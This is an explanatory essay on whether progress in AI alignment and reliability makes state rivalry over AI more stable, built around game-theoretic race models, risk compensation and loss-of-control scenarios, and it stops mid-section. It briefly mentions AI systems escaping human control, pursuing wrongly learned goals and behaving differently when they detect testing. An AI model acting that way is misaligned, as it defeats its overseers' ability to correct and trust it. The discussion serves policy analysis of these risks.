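# Whether Progress in AI Alignment and Reliability Makes Rivalry Between States More Stable

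## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

States and companies that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all face the danger that their systems could escape human control. Researchers in AI alignment try to reduce that danger by getting systems to do what their developers or operators intend. Scholars of international relations, economists and philosophers have begun to ask how success would affect the competition, especially between the United States and China.

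One view is that safer AI calms rivals, because each state has less to fear from the other's mistakes and rushing to compete does less damage. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, describes the danger that safer AI is meant to remove: fierce rivalry leads developers to cut corners on safety, which could cause a catastrophic accident or a war.

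The opposite view is that the danger was holding rivals back, so removing it speeds them up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate that halting work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, serves each state's own interest if the state considers losing control bad enough. The same calculation implies that a state that is less afraid of losing control has less reason to stop. A related effect is risk compensation, or taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find conditions under which this effect can cancel or even reverse the benefit of a safety improvement.

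Both views can be right, because each system may become less likely to fail while rivals build more systems, build them sooner, and trust them with more tasks.

### Strategic stability

The word "stability" comes from nuclear strategy, where, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed, its users have never agreed on one meaning. In the narrowest sense, strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build up their forces (arms-race stability). *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of American and Soviet arms control, traces the idea to a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They worried that if firing first gives a side an enormous advantage, each side will keep its forces ready to do so, and a war that neither wants can begin because each thinks the other is about to attack.

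The multiple-warhead missile, or MIRV, shows how a technology can reduce crisis stability. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in fixed silos. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it gains nothing by the exchange. With ten accurate warheads per missile, ten missiles can threaten all 100 silos and leave the attacker 90 in reserve, which gives each side a reason to fire first. In practice, accurate multiple warheads threatened a far larger share of the Soviet force than of the American one because, by American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and the United States only 24 percent.

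Missile defence is the standard example in discussions of arms-race stability, because a shield gives the other side a reason to build more missiles to get through it. The preamble to the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, which Russia in Global Affairs quotes, said that limits on such defences "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The example is a useful warning about alignment because a missile shield only protects, but is still destabilising because of what its owner might do once protected. The comparison is limited because alignment can also protect the rival, who would suffer from an accident along with everyone else.

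For AI, the crisis question is whether a state would gain by attacking a rival's data centres or weapons before the rival's systems mature. The arms-race question is whether it would gain more by racing (developing as fast as possible) than by pacing (developing capability only as fast as safety can keep up). An advance in alignment could make rivalry more stable in one of these senses and less stable in the other. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the Reagan administration also used the language of stability as a bargaining tool, presenting new American weapons as stabilising and Soviet heavy missiles as destabilising to tip the balance in its favour. A state with a lead in AI could use the language of safety in the same way.

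### Alignment, reliability and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or operators intend, including when nobody is watching it. Behavior when unwatched matters because models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and may behave differently in each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment drawing on over 100 experts, defines alignment more loosely, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

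The effect of alignment on rivalry between states depends heavily on which humans the systems are aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, separate the technical question of how to make a system pursue a given goal from the ethical question of which goals it should pursue. A system aligned with a general who plans an invasion will help with the invasion, while one aligned with everyone's good would presumably refuse. Governments have an obvious reason to want systems that obey them, and progress on obedience need not bring any progress on aligning systems with everyone's good.

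Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task without error across the conditions it meets in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) breaks it into questions: whether the same task gives the same outcome when run again, whether performance holds up when someone rephrases the request or a tool fails, whether the system is correct when it is confident, and how often it breaks a rule.

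*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) turns such questions into scores. To measure consistency of outcome, testers run each task several times, record the share of successes *p*, and give the task a score of (2*p* − 1)². A system that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A system that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Consistency is therefore only part of reliability, and a buyer would also want to know the success rate.

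A reliable system can still be misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead. It could navigate well but had learned the wrong goal, so a more reliable version would have reached the wrong place more often.

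The two kinds of failure also harm different people. When an AI system invents a legal precedent, the lawyer and the client suffer. A loss of control over superintelligence would threaten both the developer and its rival, as Roussel and colleagues stress, so each state has a direct stake in the other's safety. But an unreliable early-warning system could also harm both sides, by dragging them into a war.

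Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think such cases are implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that they could even lead to human extinction.

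That assessment lists three conditions for a loss of control. Systems must have the capability to undermine human control, they must have a tendency to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Alignment reduces the tendency, but it may increase the opportunity, because people give more access and authority to systems they trust.

### Two fears about a rival's AI

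A government can fear that nobody will be able to control a rival's AI, or that the rival will control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar division. It treats being overtaken by a rival and entering a war unintentionally as dangers familiar from earlier arms races, and losing control of the technology altogether as the new danger.

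Aligning an AI with its operator's wishes reduces the danger that the machine takes over but increases the danger that its owner misuses it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people cannot carry out a deliberate plan with a system that does not do what they want, so a badly misaligned AI is of little use for conquest. How much alignment increases the danger of misuse depends on whether the owner would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would let any state safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

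*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a numerical example of a government that weighs both fears. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of it. If the United States holds off, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that carries the lower risk.

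If the American chance of losing control were instead 30 percent, waiting would be safer. An alignment advance that cut that chance to 10 percent would lead the US government to build instead of wait. Giving China the same technique would not change the American calculation, provided China stayed just as likely to build, because it would only replace some cases of lost control with cases of Chinese dominance, which the US government in this example considers equally bad. The example is deliberately stark, and a government that considered dominance less bad than extinction would see some value in sharing the technique.

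### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In Katzke and Futerman's example, China's behaviour has a fixed probability. In reality, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theory represents this with a payoff table, which gives each player a number for every combination of choices, with higher numbers for outcomes that player prefers. A combination is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

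In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* to present the case for racing, which they then reject. Each cell lists State A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
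| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A races in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers racing if the other races. The payoffs below are from Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence has this form. Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the order is reversed here to put the row player's first, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

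| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a state that breaks it drops from 10 to 2. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that stops alone drops from 1 to 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore hold back if *p* is above one ninth, about 11 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*. The 11 percent threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but the contrast between the games depends only on how the payoffs are ranked.

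Alignment progress can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in the trust dilemma the payoff from racing alone is only 2, because doing so would probably end in disaster. If better alignment raised that payoff to 12 and left the others unchanged, each side would want to race even when its rival held back, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals already in a prisoner's dilemma race with or without the advance, and better alignment can make their race less deadly.

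### What an advance in alignment can change

"Progress in alignment" covers at least five different changes, and the effect on rivals may differ for each.

- An advance can lower the chance of disaster at a given capability. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a better technique might cut that figure with no change in the state's speed. Models that follow a race through time use a hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A steady hazard of 2 percent a year adds up to a risk of about 18 percent over ten years. Halving the hazard brings the ten-year risk just under 10 percent.

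- It can reduce the speed that a developer gives up for safety. Roussel and colleagues call safety "a tax on capability", since checks and staged releases slow a project down. A cheaper technique lets a careful state keep up with a careless one.

- It can raise the rate at which safety knowledge grows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. A leader that pauses must wait for the threshold to catch up, and doubling the threshold's speed cuts a four-year wait to two. In their model faster safety progress favours pacing, while a lower hazard favours racing, so two changes that both look like progress on safety can have opposite effects.

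- It can change who holds the technique. One side may keep it, or both may have it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a lesson from nuclear safety cooperation: sharing the more complex technologies takes a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

- It can change what each side believes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model how the danger of a race depends on what states know about capabilities. The strategist Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability turns on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A state may solve its control problem and fail to convince its rival. It may also believe wrongly that it has solved the problem, and then it races with the danger intact.

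## How fear of losing control can hold rivals back

Fear of losing control restrains a state from racing if the likelihood and severity of a disaster seem great enough to outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could meet this condition, as do Roussel and colleagues. Neither paper is mainly about progress in alignment, but both arguments depend on how dangerous racing is, so we can work out how they change as the danger falls.

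### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to build superintelligence. One is that it would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. For that to happen, the system would have to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, and its capability would have to come in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their states' survival, a view of state behaviour known as defensive realism.

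They argue that, on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it. A machine that could overwhelm the world's militaries would also threaten its builder if it escaped control. The sudden leap would leave researchers little time to learn to control each new system, and methods that worked on a weak system could fail on a much stronger one. A rival that learned of the project in time might attack it. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators would give a few people so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

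Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10 in their trust dilemma and racing alone a value of only 2. With a gap that large, a state can hold back despite serious doubts about its rival, so they conclude that verification would not need to be perfect. They also think verification is feasible, because a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide.

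Those payoffs are fixed numbers, so they don't show the effect of better alignment. Suppose instead that a state cares only about survival, and gets 1 if it survives as an independent power and 0 if it is destroyed or dominated. If both states hold back, each gets 1. If one races alone, it survives unless racing causes a catastrophe, which has probability *p*, so it gets 1 − *p*, and the state that held back gets 0. If both race, each has half that chance of surviving and gets (1 − *p*)/2.

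A state that only wants to survive then does best to hold back if its rival does, however small *p* becomes, because it gains nothing by winning. But as *p* falls, the state needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back too. It needs to be about 74 percent sure if *p* is 15 percent, 90 percent sure if *p* is 5 percent, and 98 percent sure if *p* is 1 percent. With better alignment, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the states need far better verification than Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

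Alignment would not remove the other dangers they describe, and these could still discourage states from racing. The danger of attack might even grow once a rival's AI became controllable. The danger to democracy is a less dependable restraint, since the officials who would hold the new power may welcome having it. Relying on this restraint is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that states care most about survival, because a state can survive losing its democracy.

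### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues give states something to gain by winning. Two states each decide whether to race or to pause, and one of them eventually wins. Pausing means putting safety first, so a state that pauses can still win, though it is less likely to if its rival races. Four variables determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two states are equal.
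- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. It can be far above 1, because a state may consider extinction much worse than victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When it is high, a lead or a sprint does less to settle who wins.

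In the model, a winner that paused runs no risk of catastrophe, while one that raced runs a 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5 percent, but in surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a comparable catastrophe. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent is a judgement that falls between these estimates. The survey questions were about advanced AI in general, whereas Roussel and colleagues apply the figure only to a state that races.

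Depending on the four variables, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds".

| World | Stable outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that racing offers neither side a worthwhile gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each prefers a mutual pause but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
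| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

Formulas in the paper's appendix give numerical values for the boundaries. For two equal states, with the prize for winning (*W*) at 1 and low uncertainty, preemption holds if *C* is below about 1.6, trust holds between 1.6 and 8.9, and safe harmony holds above that. If *W* falls to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes possible once *C* reaches 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect.

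Suppose that better alignment cuts the risk of racing from 15 percent to 5 percent. In the model, a racer gains speed by skimping on safety, so a safer racer is also slower, and the value of *C* needed for a mutual pause rises only from 1.6 to 2.9. But an advance in alignment could make racing safer without slowing it down, in which case the required value would rise to 6.8. Two states that put *C* at 5 would then move from the world of trust to the world of preemption.

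If the states are unequal, the laggard may stop pausing first. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused, and *C* is again 5. Both states pause when the risk is 15 percent. If the risk falls to 5 percent and the racer's speed is unchanged, the laggard does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 5 percent to 19 percent. The leader still does better by pausing, because it will probably win anyway and its own caution keeps the most likely winner safe. An advance that lowers the risk for both states has thus moved them from harmony, in which both pause, to subversion, in which only the laggard races.

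Roussel and colleagues are optimistic about a moratorium because they think governments and the public have come to see uncontrolled superintelligence as more harmful since 2023. But the statements and opinion polls they cite combine judgements of how bad a catastrophe would be with judgements of how likely it is. Alignment progress would make a catastrophe seem less likely, even if people still thought it would be just as bad.

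The model also assumes that states choose only once and that the race ends when one of them wins. The paper acknowledges that a real loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, which could also escape control. Winning with a well-aligned system would then not be enough to make a state safe.

### An illustration with two equal states

A simpler example, with numbers chosen for convenience, shows how alignment progress affects a pause. Two equal states each value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. If one or both race, a catastrophe occurs with the same probability, *p*.

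A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.9(1 − *p*) − *pC*, which is its chance of winning without a catastrophe minus the expected cost of a catastrophe. The pause is therefore stable only if

*C* ≥ (0.9(1 − *p*) − 0.5) / *p*.

For fear alone to hold a state back, *C* has to be at least about 1.8 when the risk is 15 percent, 7.1 when it is 5 percent, and 39 when it is 1 percent. So the safer racing becomes, the more a state has to fear a catastrophe to be held back.

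Suppose both states put *C* at 3. The table shows State A's payoff before and after an advance that cuts the risk from 15 percent to 5 percent.

| What the states do | Risk of 15% | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A races alone | 0.315 | 0.705 |
| Both race | −0.025 | 0.325 |
| A pauses alone | −0.365 | −0.055 |

When the risk of losing control is 15 percent, the game is a trust dilemma. A state that breaks a mutual pause lowers its own payoff from 0.5 to 0.315, but it also loses by pausing alone. It should therefore pause if it is at least 65 percent sure that its rival will. When the risk is 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from the first type to the second when the risk falls to just over 10 percent.

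If fear had led both states to pause, the advance leads them to race, and each one's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.325. If they were already racing, the advance raises each one's payoff from −0.025 to 0.325. For an observer who doesn't know which case applies, the advance helps on average unless the chance that the states had been pausing is above two-thirds.

The size of the advance matters too. The pause breaks down whether the risk falls to 10 percent or to 1 percent, but each state gets only 0.15 in the first case and 0.465, almost as much as before, in the second. In this example the worst advance is one that makes racing just safe enough to tempt both states. The example leaves out anything both sides might gain from having advanced AI sooner, which could make a race at very low risk better for both than a pause.

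In another model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the tipping point is where a shared cost of fast development equals the expected gain from being the only country to develop fast. That gain is the increase in a country's chance of being first to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and in a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a trust dilemma if the cost is larger.

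In the illustration, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent, a gain of 0.4 if winning is worth 1. In a catastrophe, a lone racer loses 3.9, which is 3 from the catastrophe itself plus the 0.9 it could otherwise have expected. The expected loss is greater than the gain when the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent (0.585), but smaller when the risk is 5 percent (0.195).

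Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that invest over many rounds and earn something from AI in each one. Restraint can then survive even when the shared cost is less than the gain, as long as careful development earns more in the meantime. In the illustration at 5 percent risk, the gain exceeds the cost by 0.205. If AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development would need to earn only about 0.023 more per round than breaking away. If the chance were 50 percent, it would need to earn 0.205 more. But fast development may earn more, which would give countries another reason to race.

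*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher who writes on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas, gives a rule of thumb for when the race is a trust dilemma. It assumes that a state that builds alone is certain to win the race, and that winning is as good as losing is bad. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust dilemma whenever the risk of doom is above 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Governments that truly considered extinction that much worse could still have a good reason for restraint after a great deal of alignment progress.

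### Why fear may fail to restrain anyone

Leaders may not believe in the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the costs and benefits the same way, and note that different perceptions would change the game. In the illustration, suppose State A thinks the risk is 15 percent and State B thinks it is 5 percent. B will race whatever A does. If A knows that, its fear won't stop it from racing too, because by its own estimate racing gives it −0.025 and pausing alone gives it −0.365. Fear can support a mutual pause only if both states are sufficiently afraid and each is confident that the other is.

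Leaders may also believe in the risk but fear defeat more. In the illustration, a state that considers being dominated as bad as being destroyed has a *C* of 0 and will break a mutual pause unless the risk is at least 44 percent. This helps to explain a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The post replies that 50 percent is the right threshold only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Since the post assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, Ash's figure fits a state that considers defeat as bad as extinction.

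Some officials put speed ahead of alignment. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told American commanders that being too slow is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Another Pentagon strategy, which covers AI on warships and with Marine Corps units, makes the same judgement, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Both documents are about military uses of AI, so they give little indication of how the officials would weigh a risk of extinction. But they are direct evidence that a defence ministry can acknowledge an alignment risk and decide to accept it.

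In a more theoretical objection, Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody. Each state is choosing between deploying first and letting its rival deploy first. If the winner's AI escapes control, the loser suffers as much as the winner, so the harm is the same under either choice and doesn't affect the decision.

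The same thing happens in the illustration. If B is racing, A gets 0.5(1 − *p*) − *pC* by racing and 0.1(1 − *p*) − *pC* by pausing. Racing is better by 0.4(1 − *p*), however large *C* is. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. On this account, alignment progress is simply an improvement, because it makes the race less deadly and there is no restraint for it to remove.

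Tan reaches a different conclusion from Abraham and colleagues partly because Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The cancellation also depends on assuming that a state's own caution does nothing to reduce the danger while its rival is racing. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner is safe, so a state that pauses lowers the overall risk to the extent that it might still win. In their model, a high enough value of *C* therefore makes a state pause even when its rival is racing. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how likely the cautious state is to win, and on whether the loser's AI could still cause a catastrophe.

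Governments may also misjudge which game they are in. Two states in a trust dilemma will race if each believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will then see the other's racing as proof that it was right. Even two states that understand their position may fail to stop. *Racing to Ruin*, a study by researchers at MIT and Columbia summarised in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), models two firms whose development raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If the firms can monitor each other well, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first is gambling that the other is rational and will follow.

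The outcome depends on the initial level of trust. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Trust must be high before it becomes very unlikely that two rational firms will race forever. Better monitoring can initially make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop more attractive.

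Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any agreement to fail for a related reason. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, he argues that governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake. In a close race, each would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other was about to. The post replies that if the risk is high enough, a state that breaks out harms itself, so the hard part of an agreement is assuring each state that the other will hold back. That reply is sound for a trust dilemma, but it is less convincing as alignment improves, because breaking out becomes safer and so more tempting.

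### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer several of these objections in their argument that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
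|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of mutual racing because it would bring several catastrophic risks at once. They lower the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage might require a very large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only partly right. In the third row, a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much cooperation is worth.

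Alignment progress would weaken some of these steps. They doubt that a winner would dominate partly because a very rapid burst of AI progress might leave no human in control, and better alignment makes that less likely. But they list five catastrophic risks, and technical alignment alone addresses only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still misuse an aligned system to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival from building one. Rapid disruption could bring down one social system after another. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI, each time for good reasons, until they no longer governed themselves. If governments feared these outcomes as much as a takeover, solving alignment would remove only part of their reason for restraint.

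They answer the claim that a rival will race anyway by saying that no rival is certain to. They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent were bound to race, because they consider the case unrealistic. A state that races also makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing the rival that it has to, so believing that a race is unavoidable can help cause one.

In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers were releasing many advanced models for anyone to download. Hegseth's strategy, issued a few months later, describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. It concerns how the armed forces adopt AI and does not refute their claim about AGI, but it is the kind of announcement they warn could start a race.

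They also argue that a state has options besides racing and waiting to lose. It could threaten to sabotage any project that went too far, although they are unsure about this because it could lead to war. They have more confidence in cooperation, which could begin with joint safety research or mandatory testing and extend to verified limits backed by economic sanctions. Sanctions matter especially if alignment has made racing more tempting. A state can use verification to find out whether its rival is cheating, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side wants to cheat even when it knows the other is not. Penalties make cheating less attractive, and if large enough they can turn the game back into a trust dilemma.

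Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that safety research depends on restraint. A test that finds a system dangerous does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. If an early success in alignment ended a pause, researchers could therefore have less time for the work needed to control the next generation of systems.

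## When safer technology leads rivals to take more risk

In most of the models so far, a state chooses only whether to race or pause. A state that is already racing must also decide how much testing to skip, how powerful a system to deploy, and how soon. Better alignment can lead it to take more risk in these decisions. This effect, called risk compensation, can offset part or all of the safety gain, or even outweigh it.

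*Safety Not Guaranteed* distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, which is taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm. A driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes is compensating for a lower chance of crashing, whereas speeding up because an insurer will pay for the damage is moral hazard. In AI, a technique that makes systems less likely to escape control could cause risk compensation, while a government promise to cover developers' losses could cause moral hazard.

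Some writers treat the two as one effect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) does this when it discusses developers who might let AI agents guess more often because software can easily undo the agents' mistakes, while other people have to deal with the constant repairs. The difference matters for policy because making developers pay for the harm they cause would reduce moral hazard, but a developer that already expects to suffer in a disaster can still take more risk when a disaster becomes less likely.

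### Evidence from seat belts and helmets

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would trade some of the extra safety from US car safety standards for more aggressive driving, and concluded that the standards had no overall effect. Later research showed that his results were wrong, according to *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on whether people take more risks when they use a drug that prevents HIV.

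Using data on seat belt use from every US jurisdiction, Cohen and Einav (2003) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* that wearing belts reduced road deaths, though by much less than the official estimate. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. Anderson and colleagues replicated the study in 2023, according to FORRT's entry of the same title in an atlas of replications, and linked the stricter kind of seat belt law to a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among people in cars.

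The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019). Eighteen did not support the idea that helmet wearers take more risks, three had mixed results, and the two supporting it came from the same laboratory. A few other studies do find an effect. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites one in which men, but not women, cycled faster when wearing a helmet. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted volunteers with an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests, although a helmet could not have made the tests safer.

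Drivers therefore seem to keep most of a safety gain. But a driver saves only a few minutes by speeding, whereas a state that wins a race might gain a lasting advantage. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that studies competition over AI, considers this the key difference, because competitors take on extra risk to beat each other. It expects them to offset more of a safety gain where much of the harm falls on outsiders and where there is no regulation. Both conditions could hold in a race between states, so the road studies are weak evidence about how much of a safety gain states would offset by taking more risk.

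### How a safety gain can disappear

A simple example shows how an actor can completely offset a safety gain by pushing for more performance, even without a rival. The actor chooses a level of performance, *x*, between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is *kx*, where *k* is how dangerous the technology is. The actor gets *x* if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so it maximises its expected payoff, *x*(1 − *kx*).

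The best choice is *x* = 1/(2*k*), or the ceiling of 1 if the formula gives a higher value. Until performance reaches that ceiling, the chance of disaster is *k* × 1/(2*k*), which is 50 percent whatever the value of *k*. Better alignment lowers *k*, and the actor turns the whole improvement into higher performance. As *k* falls from 1 to 0.5, the actor's payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but anyone else who would suffer in a disaster is no safer. When *k* is below 0.5, performance is already at its ceiling, so further improvements reduce the risk.

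The 50 percent figure assumes that an actor loses only the reward it was hoping for in a disaster. If a disaster also destroys something worth 1 that the actor already has, the actor instead maximises *x*(1 − *kx*) − *kx*, which changes the results.

| Danger of the technology (*k*) | Performance, no extra loss | Chance of disaster | Performance, extra loss of 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
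| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.17 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

An actor with something to lose does nothing when *k* is 1, because no level of performance is worth the danger. As the technology becomes safer, the actor takes more risk, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent before it starts to fall. It rises because the actor was cautious at first and so had room to take more risk.

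### The original race model

A rival adds another reason to take risks. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) traces research on this problem to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

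A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, is how bad a rival's victory is for the team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is. The second-placed team can overtake the leader by cutting safety, so the leader must cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the second team. At that point, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 0.25, the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

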